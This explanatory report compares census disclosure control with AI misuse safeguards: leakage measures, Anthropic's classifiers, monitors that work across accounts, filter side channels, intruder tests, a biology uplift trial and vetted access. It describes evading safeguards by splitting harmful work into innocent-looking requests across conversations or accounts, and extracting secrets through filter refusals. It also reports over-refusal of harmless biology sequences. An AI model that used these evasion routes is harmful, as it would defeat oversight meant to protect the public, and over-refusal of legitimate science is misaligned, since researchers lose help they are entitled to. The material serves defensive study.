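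Confidence rises ninefold in both cases, so the logarithm alone would give them the same score. But an attacker who is less than 1 per cent sure of an answer can hardly act on it. Multiplying by the final confidence makes the score reflect this. Counting how many more questions the attacker gets right is cruder because it misses any rise in confidence too small to change the attacker's answer.

The employee in the example starts with a confidence of 0.25 in Bordeaux. Either reply alone would raise it to 0.5, a leakage of about 0.35. The two together raise it to 1, a leakage of about 1.39.

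The measure accounts for what a person already knows. Someone who is already 90 per cent sure of the answer can gain at most 0.11, because they have little left to learn. But the measure does not account for how harmful the answer is, so a minor secret and a catastrophic one can have the same score.

It also counts only the forbidden answers, so Glukhov and colleagues don't treat it as a failure if the replies convince an attacker of a wrong answer. An assistant could therefore reduce its leakage by giving false replies, much as Ha and colleagues trained a model to give invented birthdays, but honest users would receive them too.

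### A limit on leakage

To get a guarantee, a developer would set a limit, also written ε, on the average leakage from one question. The limit would have to hold for the worst possible question and for every attacker the developer wants to guard against. This ε limits how much an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer can grow, whereas the ε of differential privacy limits the effect of one record.

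An attacker can start a new conversation for each question, so Glukhov and colleagues assume that the safeguard has no memory of earlier ones. They prove that for *k* questions

total leakage ≤ *k*ε + a term for dependence between the replies.

The first part works like composition in differential privacy, where the privacy budgets of separate releases add up. The extra term accounts for the possibility that two replies are harmless separately but revealing when combined.

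Suppose the secret is whether a hidden coin shows heads. One reply says the coin matches a second hidden coin, and another says the second coin shows heads. Either reply alone leaves the odds even, so its leakage is zero. Together they reveal the secret, and the leakage is 0.69.

The extra term is zero if each reply follows from the secret alone, as in the office example. Replies about a scientific subject usually depend on many other facts, so a developer cannot assume the term is zero.

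The limit also applies to an average over the possible replies, so a particular conversation can leak more. In the office example, the two replies together leaked four times as much as either did alone.

### Withholding answers at random

In an earlier version of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a safeguard that would meet such a limit. The assistant gives its real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns an empty reply. They adapted the idea from a survey method, published by Mangat in 1994, that uses chance to protect people who answer sensitive questions. The probability is

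*t* = ε / (the most that one answer could leak),

or 1 if no answer could leak more than ε.

Suppose one answer can leak as much as 1.0, and the developer will accept a total leakage of 0.5 over 20 questions. Each question can then leak 0.025 on average, so *t* is 0.025. The assistant answers only one question in 40, even if the extra term is zero.

An attacker who asked the same question 20 times would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one real answer. The average leakage would be about 0.4, which is within the limit, but about four in ten such attackers would learn everything there is to learn from the answer.

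In a statistical database, a refusal to answer can itself reveal protected information. The method does avoid this problem, because the assistant withholds every answer with the same probability, regardless of its content, so an empty reply reveals nothing about the withheld answer.

This protection makes the assistant much less useful to honest users. If an empty reply has no value to them, the assistant's utility falls to 2.5 per cent of what it was.

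A cleverer safeguard might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard meeting the limit also restricts what honest users can learn. The restriction is tighter when an honest question more closely resembles a dangerous one. Someone asking about medieval history could learn a great deal, because the answer has nothing to do with making a weapon. A vaccine researcher who needs almost the same answer as an attacker could learn little more than ε, unless the replies also made attackers more confident in harmless answers.

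### What a developer would need to know

To calculate *t*, a developer needs a list of every forbidden question and its forbidden answers, and no such list exists for biology.

The developer must also decide what attackers might already believe. An attacker who starts with a confidence of 0.001 and ends up certain gains 6.9. If the developer used that figure for the worst answer instead of 1.0, the assistant could answer only roughly one question in 276. The possible leakage grows without limit as starting confidence approaches zero, so a developer who tried to guard against every starting confidence, however low, would have to withhold everything.

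The calculation also needs a maximum number of questions per attacker, which someone with several accounts can exceed. Even for a single question, finding the worst case means searching every prompt a person could write.

Glukhov and colleagues offer random withholding as an illustration and did not test it on a model. The leakage score is more practical than the guarantee. Researchers can use a small model as the attacker, read its confidence in each quiz answer from the probabilities it calculates, and compare safeguards by how much that confidence rises.

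### Classifiers on questions and answers

AI companies rely mainly on classifiers that check users' prompts and the model's replies. An early version, which Anthropic described in 2025, used a separate classifier for each. It added about 23 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system. It judges each reply together with the question, because a reply that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous as an answer to a particular question. Anthropic trains the system's classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

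The system works in two stages to save computing. A probe checks every exchange using a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. It sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of the total, to a separate classifier. The system then combines the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to stop the reply.

The table compares four versions. An attack counts as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The top row is a later build of the 2025 design that refused less traffic than the original.

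| | Computing cost (top row = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

The cost saving is large and clear. The security differences are less certain, because the bottom three rows include only eight serious failures in total. In about 1,700 hours of attempts on the final version, no tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts from outside the testing programme did find such jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

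In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and measured a final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or 500 exchanges in a million. Some of those refusals would have been justified, so the rate of wrongful refusals was lower.

An average over all traffic is a poor guide to the effect on biologists, though, because most users never ask about biology. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives refusal rates for three Claude models on 844 biological sequences, some harmless and some from toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind. These figures cover all refusals, not only those by classifiers,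 but they show how much of the burden can fall on one profession.

By November 2026, Anthropic had decided that its classifiers were not good enough for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", but the quoted passage doesn't define that standard.

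The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had previously held back its Mythos model for four months.

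The pause on releases costs Anthropic sales and keeps useful models from the public, though the company can still offer them to vetted users. But better classifiers of this kind would solve only part of the problem, because they detect dangerous exchanges, and an attacker who asks permitted questions in separate conversations may never produce one.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

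*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines such an attack as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful aim although no single request does. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against thirty targets around the world, splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

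*TwinGate* (2026) cites evidence that filters with no memory of earlier requests miss harmful aims spread over several harmless-looking requests and also flag too much legitimate multi-step work.

Brown and colleagues built a rough equivalent of query auditing for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request and its context into numbers that represent their meaning, and uses these to group the request with similar ones from other accounts. If a request scores high, or a group contains several moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

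Brown and colleagues tested the system on cyberattacks hidden in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81 to 87 per cent of the attacks and refused 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75 per cent and refused 2.7 per cent. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have received answers to other requests.

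With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8 per cent of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55 per cent, while each wrongly refused 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. At that rate, each would wrongly refuse about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the 272 harmful ones. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer in real traffic, so a company would have to accept far more wrongful refusals for each attack it stopped, or raise the threshold for refusing and miss more attacks.

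The extra checks caused almost no delay for about 99 per cent of requests. They also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse similar versions from different accounts. Six testers attacked successive versions of the system for two months, and Brown and colleagues used the results to improve it. They say the system doesn't solve the problem, since a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reached the same conclusion about a similar monitor, in tests that included biology.

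Someone gathering dangerous knowledge may be harder to catch than someone attacking a computer. A cyberattack has to end in an action against a target, but a person collecting facts about a disease can ask the same questions as a medical student. A database auditor can prove that two totals reveal a salary, but a chat monitor can only estimate the purpose of a group of questions.

### What refusals and filters give away

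A classifier refuses some subjects more than others, so its refusals can reveal information that random withholding would not. In the *BioFirewall* results, Claude Opus 4.8 was about 11.5 times as likely to refuse a toxin as a harmless sequence. A user who thought a sequence equally likely to be either could, after a refusal, be 92 per cent sure that it was a toxin. The leakage by Glukhov and colleagues' measure is 0.56, more than the whole allowance for 20 questions in the earlier example.

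Filters that protect private text can leak too. Some assistants block any output that matches their training data, to stop the model from reciting it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can reveal what the training data contains. If the filter blocks every match, any passage the assistant produces can't have been in the data. If the assistant fails to produce a passage it would otherwise almost certainly have completed, the filter probably blocked it, so the passage was probably in the data.

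Debenedetti and colleagues applied this reasoning to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with a filter that users could switch on or off. They checked code that programmers had added to a public project at different times and concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around October 2021.

They also ran a simulation with secret cryptographic keys, the long strings of characters that protect computer accounts. They added 1,000 keys to the list of text that a filter would block, but did not train the language model on them, so any leak could come only from the filter. By observing what the filter blocked, they recovered about 90 per cent of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average.

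Training the model with differential privacy would not have helped, because the filter compares each output with the original documents. Adding a single document can make the filter always block a passage it had always allowed, and no finite epsilon allows such a change. A guarantee like VaultGemma's therefore covers only the model, not an assistant that combines the model with this kind of filter.

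Removing duplicates before training can weaken a differential privacy guarantee, because one person's document may determine whether the developer keeps or deletes others. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one picture in the training data of an image classifier. The training was supposed to have an epsilon of 1, but its true epsilon was at least 7.5 when they included the removal of duplicates. They still recommend removing duplicates, because leaving them in does more harm in practice.

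Anthropic's weapons classifiers don't have the same flaw, since they learn from artificial examples and don't check replies against the model's training data. But a monitor that pools requests from many accounts can leak information about its users. Debenedetti and colleagues studied a filter for image classifiers that remembered every user's pictures and rejected new ones that were too similar. They submitted 1,000 pictures that others had already used and 1,000 that nobody had, and told the two sets apart without a mistake using only the rejections.

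A company could avoid this by keeping each user's history separate, but then it couldn't catch an attacker with several accounts. Brown and colleagues' monitor should leak less than the image filter, because it reviews a group only after several suspicious requests or a high score. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, the further precaution of having the filter wait for a randomly chosen number of similar requests before it rejects one.

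## Tests with human attackers: census intruders and laboratory novices

Calculations and automated attacks can show what someone could learn from a table or a model, but not how many people would manage it. Some statistical agencies therefore run intruder tests. The agency gives volunteers the figures it plans to publish, asks them to identify someone, and checks their claims against the original records.

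A British court case made this kind of evidence more important. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, asked the Department of Health for statistics on abortions for certain types of abnormality. The department withheld all counts from one to nine because it feared they could expose individual women. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the detailed figures were not personal data. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) reports that the department's lack of practical evidence that anyone could be identified mattered greatly to the decision.

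### Census staff look for their neighbours

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) protected the 2011 census mainly by swapping similar households between areas. Its rules allowed publishing a count of one if there was "sufficient uncertainty" about whether the count was real. The phrase had no agreed meaning, but Tudor and colleagues at the ONS took it to require at least that most claims to have identified someone should be wrong.

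They recruited 18 people. The census data was still unpublished, so each recruit needed security clearance and had to be an ONS employee or contractor. Many knew the census well, but only two had much experience of disclosure control.

Each volunteer chose an area and received 89 tables about it. Most covered either neighbourhoods of at least 5,000 people or much smaller areas of at least 100 people and 40 households. The volunteers had about three and a half hours and two laptops, one with the tables and the other with unrestricted internet access. They also had a guide to finding people online and could spend up to £50 on websites that sell personal details.

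The volunteers made more than 50 claims (ONS kept the exact number secret). Two made none, and nobody made more than eight. The published breakdowns imply that about 45 per cent of the claims were right.

| How sure the volunteer was (%) | Claims that were right (%) |
|---|---|
| 80–100 | 47 |
| 60–79 | 67 |
| 40–59 | 38 |
| 20–39 | 11 |
| 0–19 | 0 |

The tables met the minimum standard overall, though not comfortably. Two-thirds of the claims in the 60–79 per cent band were right. Volunteers were right in 61 per cent of claims about their own households and relatives, but only 36 per cent of claims about neighbours. The groups are small, so the drop in the top band may be due to chance.

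Finding yourself in a table does little harm, and the volunteers claimed to have learned something new about a person in only a tiny number of cases. Some of those claims were wrong. However, some volunteers may have stopped looking once they had recognised someone. Only one claim was about a person the volunteer did not already know, and it was wrong.

Some of the errors came from swapping and from the estimates ONS had used in place of missing census forms. Others came from volunteers who misread the tables or had forgotten what they wrote on their own census forms, so a more careful intruder would have been right more often.

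The scoring may also have understated the risk. Tudor and colleagues traced each claim to a scanned census form and counted it as right only if the name and address matched. If a volunteer recognised a neighbour in a table, but ONS had swapped that neighbour with someone who had the same characteristics, the claim counted as wrong even though everything the table showed was true of the neighbour. Tudor and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the two people would probably differ in other tables.

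The volunteers also had little chance to subtract one table from another, because ONS had included only one or two from each set of similar tables. They relied mostly on tables of age and sex combined with another subject, such as industry or marital status. ONS used the results to prioritise tables for review before publication, but it made only very minor changes.

ONS ran another test for the 2021 census, which had stronger protection. ONS moved between 7 and 10 per cent of households to other areas in the data and slightly altered about 14 per cent of the counts in a typical table. *Disclosure Control for Census 2021* (ONS, 2023) reports that most volunteers failed to identify anyone, but that the test confirmed a risk in tables that combine detailed categories with small areas. The online tool for building custom 2021 tables restricts this combination by allowing at most four characteristics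 at once for the smallest areas and blocking tables with too many empty cells.

### The motivated intruder

In 2012 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommended basing such tests on whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. This intruder starts with no prior knowledge, wants to succeed and is reasonably competent, but has no specialist hacking skills or equipment. The ICO published new guidance on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Another firm, Boyes Turner, says the guidance assumes that the intruder can use resources such as the internet and will question people who know the target.

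The standard follows from the law, which treats information as anonymous if nobody has means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the people it describes. An organisation has to consider the cost, the time and the technology available, but not every theoretical possibility. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* gives the example of a table of six patients admitted to hospitals in south London with COVID-19 early in the pandemic, only one of whom is in their twenties. Few young people were in hospital with it then, so someone might be able to match that patient's row to a news story.

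This standard is much less demanding than differential privacy, whose limit holds for any attacker, whatever they know. But it is easier to apply to a particular table. The Government Analysis Function notes that officials often use intruder tests when someone makes a freedom of information request for a single count.

Tudor and colleagues considered their result good by the 2012 standard because nobody had correctly identified a stranger. Under the stricter current guidance, organisations should consider what family, friends, colleagues and doctors already know and could infer from the data, so the correct claims about neighbours would count more against the result today.

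### Novices in a laboratory

The closest equivalent for AI is an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. In earlier public studies, participants mostly looked for information or wrote plans, and the few studies that involved real laboratory work had ten participants or fewer.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied or worked in biology-related fields. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous answers.

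The participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the participants had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

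The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with models more than doubling it.

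The clearest sign that models helped came from the cell-growing task, which 68.8 per cent of people completed with models and 55.3 per cent without. A gap at least that large in the models' favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 per cent). The group with models also finished the task about six days sooner.

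Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the group with models. The models therefore seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further with them, even if few finished.

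### Why the models did not help more

Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used them most did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

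The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with access to a model asked for their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Novices could not easily tell good answers from bad ones, which may be why models that outscore experts on written tests were of limited use to them.

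The trial was also too small for how difficult the work turned out to be. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent. A developer could not rule out meaningful help for novices from the main result alone.

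Hong and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. They did the tasks separately and never carried out the whole process. The researchers therefore don't claim that any participant could have completed such a project alone. They also say the result should not be used as an estimate of the worst case, because people with more practice using models, or with better tools built around the models, might have gained more.

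### What each design can measure

In the Boston trial, five people in the control group completed the central tasks using only the internet. The group with models had four successes. Without the control group, readers might have credited the models with all four.

ONS asked its volunteers whether they had learned anything new, but it had no comparison group answering the same questions without the tables. The lack of such a comparison also caused the dispute over the 2010 US census, where critics asked how well guessing would have done. ONS also recorded the volunteers' confidence only after they had seen the tables, so the results can't be used to measure how much the tables raised it, which the measure of impermissible information leakage requires.

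An agency could fix this cheaply by asking two groups the same questions about people in an area, such as what a neighbour does for a living, and giving only one group the tables. The difference between their scores would be the uplift from the tables.

Testing people is slow and expensive, so human trials produce little data. Google could check a million passages when it measured VaultGemma's extraction rate, whereas ONS had just over 50 claims and Hong and colleagues had nine people who completed the central tasks. Participants may also have less time than a real attacker, who might spend a year. ONS gave each volunteer an afternoon, and the Boston participants had up to 156 hours.

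Small groups are especially likely to miss rare talent. If one person in a thousand had the skill to succeed, a group of 18 would include such a person about 2 per cent of the time, and a group of 77 about 7 per cent. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so their trial did not measure how much a model would help a trained biologist.

Failing to test a rare expert matters far more for weapons than for census tables. If one intruder in a thousand can identify a neighbour, the harm falls mainly on that neighbour, and an agency may reasonably accept the risk in return for useful statistics. One successful attack with a biological weapon could kill many people. ONS could therefore be satisfied when most of its volunteers' claims were wrong, but a developer can't treat a high failure rate among novices as sufficient evidence of safety.

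### When the answer is wrong

A wrong identification can still hurt someone. If a table shows one person with a serious illness in a small area, a neighbour may wrongly decide that it is the man next door and treat him as if he were ill. UK law partly recognises this. In an example from the ICO, someone uses the price of a house to infer that its owner earns about £100,000 a year. The inference is personal data about the owner even if the true income is different.

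Intruders are often overconfident. In a test after the one on the 2011 tables, ONS found that volunteers were on average 74 per cent confident in their claims, and sometimes 100 per cent, although they knew ONS had altered the figures. Some volunteers in the earlier test had worried that small counts of ethnic and religious groups would expose people. In every case they raised, they were mistaken about the count, either because of swapping or because they had misread the table.

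Respondents may stop trusting the census if they believe a table exposes them. For sensitive subjects such as religion and sexual orientation, ONS therefore sometimes uses a cruder method that hides every count below ten and rounds the rest to the nearest five, so nobody can point to a count of one. In a comparison on sample data, this method changed the figures about ten times as much in total as ONS's usual small random changes did.

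Wrong answers about weapons mostly hinder the attacker, who wastes time and materials by following them, as many of the Boston participants did when they assembled DNA. The person harmed is more likely to be an honest user, such as a student who ruins an experiment, or someone nearby if the mistake causes an accident. Bad advice might also encourage someone to begin a project they would otherwise have thought beyond them, and people with models did start more tasks in the trial.

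False personal information from a model is the closer counterpart to a wrong identification. One method of protecting private data trains a model to give an invented home address, which could send an angry person to a stranger's door.

### How quickly the results go out of date

The ICO's standard changes with technology. Its guidance says the cheaper and more practical a method becomes, the more organisations should treat it as one people are likely to use. It also tells them to keep their assessments under review.

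The 2011 volunteers had to search for people one at a time and compare the results with the tables by eye. Those who started from public information mostly gave up because they couldn't match it to a small count. An AI agent with web access could repeat that search for every household in an area and would be less likely to give up. It could also supply some of the skills that the motivated intruder is assumed to lack. In 2006 researchers at the University of Texas identified two Netflix customers in a set of film ratings without names by matching the ratings to public reviews on another website. That took specialists at the time, but a language model can now write a matching program for someone without those skills.

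An agent that searched better than people would avoid some of the human errors that made the 2011 tables look safer, so an agency that relies on a test done by hand should repeat it with such tools. Even if the agent found the right name and address, it couldn't tell from the table whether ONS had swapped that household with another.

Uplift trials go out of date even faster. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of the Boston trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. They note that specialised biology models released since the trial make far fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, the kind of work the general models had often failed to help participants with.

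## Secure data centres and vetted access to models

A statistical agency can also protect people by giving different users different amounts of detail. The public gets tables that are safe to publish. Approved researchers work on individual records in a secure data centre and take out only results that staff have checked. Researchers in the UK usually call such a centre a trusted research environment. Under the US order against noise, researchers in the American equivalents can still use other methods.

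AI developers have begun to do something similar. The public gets a model that refuses many questions about biology or computer security, and vetted specialists get one that refuses fewer.

### The Five Safes

Many UK centres organise their rules under five headings. UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* and the website *The Five Safes* define them in much the same way:

- Safe projects: the data owners have approved the research as lawful, ethical and useful to the public.
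- Safe people: the researchers have the training and permission to use the data properly.
- Safe settings: the facility limits unauthorised use and mistakes.
- Safe data: the centre has reduced the risk in the records themselves, for instance by removing names.
- Safe outputs: staff have checked that the results don't reveal confidential facts.

A published table has to be safe by itself, because the agency cannot control who reads it. A secure centre has controls on projects, people and settings, so the agency can reasonably leave much more detail in the records.

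Suppose a researcher wants to know whether asthma patients in damp housing go into hospital more often. She applies to the centre, stating her question and requesting only the records she needs. She must also take a course. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains that users of OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records, must at least complete training from the Office for National Statistics or the UK Data Service. Once the centre approves her project, she can analyse the records freely inside its system, but she can't remove anything without permission.

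When she has her results, she hides small counts and applies any other disclosure controls needed. Trained staff then check the results again before release, as OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* describes.

Staff check some kinds of results more closely than others. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that checkers examine every table of counts, because a single cell might reveal that the only female accountant in Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. Checkers usually look only briefly at a regression, which is an equation that estimates how an outcome, such as hospital stays, varies with other facts, such as age, housing and smoking. Each number in a regression depends on everyone in the data, so it seldom reveals anything about one person.

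A regression with only one or two yes-or-no facts is an exception. Suppose an equation predicts salaries in a department from whether the employee is a woman:

salary = 45,000 + 7,000 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man).

The first number is the men's average salary, and the two numbers together give the women's average. If the department has only one woman, a reader can tell from the equation that she earns 52,000. The equation is a small table in another form, and a checker can easily spot it.

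### Why a trained model is harder to check

Some researchers want to take a machine-learning model, rather than a table, out of a secure data centre. A hospital could use such a model to predict which asthma patients will need a bed, but only if the model can leave the centre where the researchers trained it.

In *Statistical disclosure controls for machine learning models*, Krueger, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021) regarded secure access to the training data as a solved problem, but not the release of models. They concluded that the risk of disclosure was real in theory and probably in practice, but found a great deal of uncertainty, even about what makes a model disclosive.

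Ritchie and colleagues give several reasons why a model isn't safe in the way a large regression is, though the two look similar at first. Even a very large regression might have only a hundred or so numbers, while a model can have millions, usually in a file that people can't read. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warns that a model may be unsafe even if a checker can't see anything disclosive in it.

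Some models contain records from their training data. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction about a new patient by finding the most similar patients in that data, so its file has to include the patients' records. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups, stores the records that determine where the boundary lies. Ritchie and colleagues found that researchers did not always realise they could not release such a file, and that checkers could not always tell the records from the parameters.

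Other models store no records but fit unusual patients so closely that membership inference can show who was in the training data. A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a model. Hiding a few numbers in a table is seldom worth the risk, but a complete medical scan is valuable and might go unnoticed among a model's millions of parameters. Ritchie and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had smuggled data out of a secure centre in their results.

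Staff also lack a clear rule for what to reject. If an attacker recovers a blurred scan from a model, the doctors who treated the patient might still recognise an unusual tumour. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into small groups. If everyone in a group had the same outcome, the tree reveals that outcome for anyone known to belong to the group. A checker can assess one such group in a table individually, but a tree may have a very large number of them, and specialists have not settled whether any one of them matters.

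Computer scientists tend to judge a model by how often an attack on it gives the right answer. Statistical agencies also worry about people who wrongly believe they have identified someone, because this can damage public trust as much as a correct identification. An agency could therefore still be worried about a model even if attacks on it rarely give the right answer.

### Testing a model before it leaves

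*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduced AI-SDC, a free set of tools later renamed SACRO-ML. One part, SafeModel, checks a researcher's choices before and during training, and the other, Attacks, tests the finished model.

SafeModel looks for settings that make a model likely to memorise its training data, using limits that each centre sets for itself. In a decision tree, one important setting is the smallest number of patients allowed in a final group. If the minimum is one, the tree might create a group for a single 83-year-old man with a rare disease and record what happened to him. A minimum of ten would prevent this, though the predictions might become less accurate.

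The tests in Attacks imitate someone trying to extract private facts. In one kind, the tester gives the model some records from its training data and some from outside it. If the model is typically 98 per cent confident about the first set and 80 per cent about the second, an attacker could use its confidence to guess whose records the researchers had used. In another kind, the tester knows most of a patient's record and tries each possible value of a missing fact, such as whether the patient smokes, to see which one best fits the model's answers.

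An average score can hide a serious leak. A model might handle the records of 9,990 out of 10,000 patients exactly as it handles records it was not trained on, and still expose the other ten patients, who probably have the most unusual records. Staff therefore need to check the worst cases as well as the average.

The University of Dundee's secure centre, HIC, describes its checks in *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. The centre may ask a researcher to fill in a form about the planned model at the start of the project. When she asks to take the model out, staff check that she understands the risks, that the training data contained no more personal detail than necessary, and that the contracts and ethical approvals are in order.

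A technical expert with full access to the model's parameters then attacks it. The expert writes a report estimating the risk that someone could recover the original records, and HIC uses the worst case when deciding whether to release the model. HIC keeps a record of each step. Its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* warns researchers that HIC can't always guarantee a release.

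The procedure of the Eastern England SDE (2026), a secure centre for health data, can end in release, revision or refusal. If a model fails because it fits its training data too closely, the researcher may be able to change the settings, retrain it and resubmit it. A nearest-neighbour model that contains patients' records needs a more basic change, because it works by storing records.

Other centres are stricter. As of December 2025, UK LLC, which holds data from long-running health studies, let researchers bring models in but not take any out, whatever the type or purpose. Its researchers therefore can't test a model on outside data or use it in a clinic. Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* takes a middle position. Data owners at its workshops felt that simulated attacks gave enough assurance to release a model, but the organisation still wants to keep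 releases to a minimum.

UK LLC's ban is hard to justify for a simple model with a few dozen parameters, which differs little from the regressions that centres routinely release. It makes more sense for large models, because passing the tests shows only that today's attacks fail, and outsiders could keep the model for years and try better attacks. However, Ritchie and colleagues point out that most research describes what attackers could do in theory, and that there is little evidence of how much these attacks matter in a working centre.

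Ritchie and colleagues suggest that a centre's managers could allow only their most trusted researchers to build models, or require researchers to show that a particular piece of code produced the file they want to release. Managers could also have someone independent review the model and code. This takes a lot of work, but a centre releases far fewer models than tables. The paper also reports advice that an expert in machine learning should double-check each model, because even a careful researcher can miss a risk.

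Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, turn advice of this kind into 28 recommendations. They assign each one to a role, such as the researcher or the centre's operator, and say whether that person must, should or could follow it. They also sort projects by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, so that staff can spend less time on low-risk models.

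One option is to keep the model on a server in a secure data centre and let outsiders send it questions. The outsiders can't inspect its parameters, but they can still learn from its answers, so the centre has to decide how many questions to allow.

### Fewer refusals for vetted users

A chat assistant given only a question can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who needs almost the same answer. Vetting gives the developer information about the person asking.

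OpenAI runs vetted access programmes for biology and for security. In biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions, and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of a programme for other vetted organisations. The security programme, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red.

| | Who qualifies | What approval unlocks |
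|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access | Selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI | More detailed answers on biology with both helpful and harmful uses |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a verified identity and a research purpose that fits their mission | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments that pass a review | Fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive security work |
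| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals from the newest general models, and access to specialised security models |

None of the programmes removes every restriction. The special access programme still blocks answers about turning biology into weapons. Even Red members need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and no Daybreak member may pass their access on to customers. OpenAI also has a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, which requires a separate application. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that the company began sponsoring access in May 2026 for vetted developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness.

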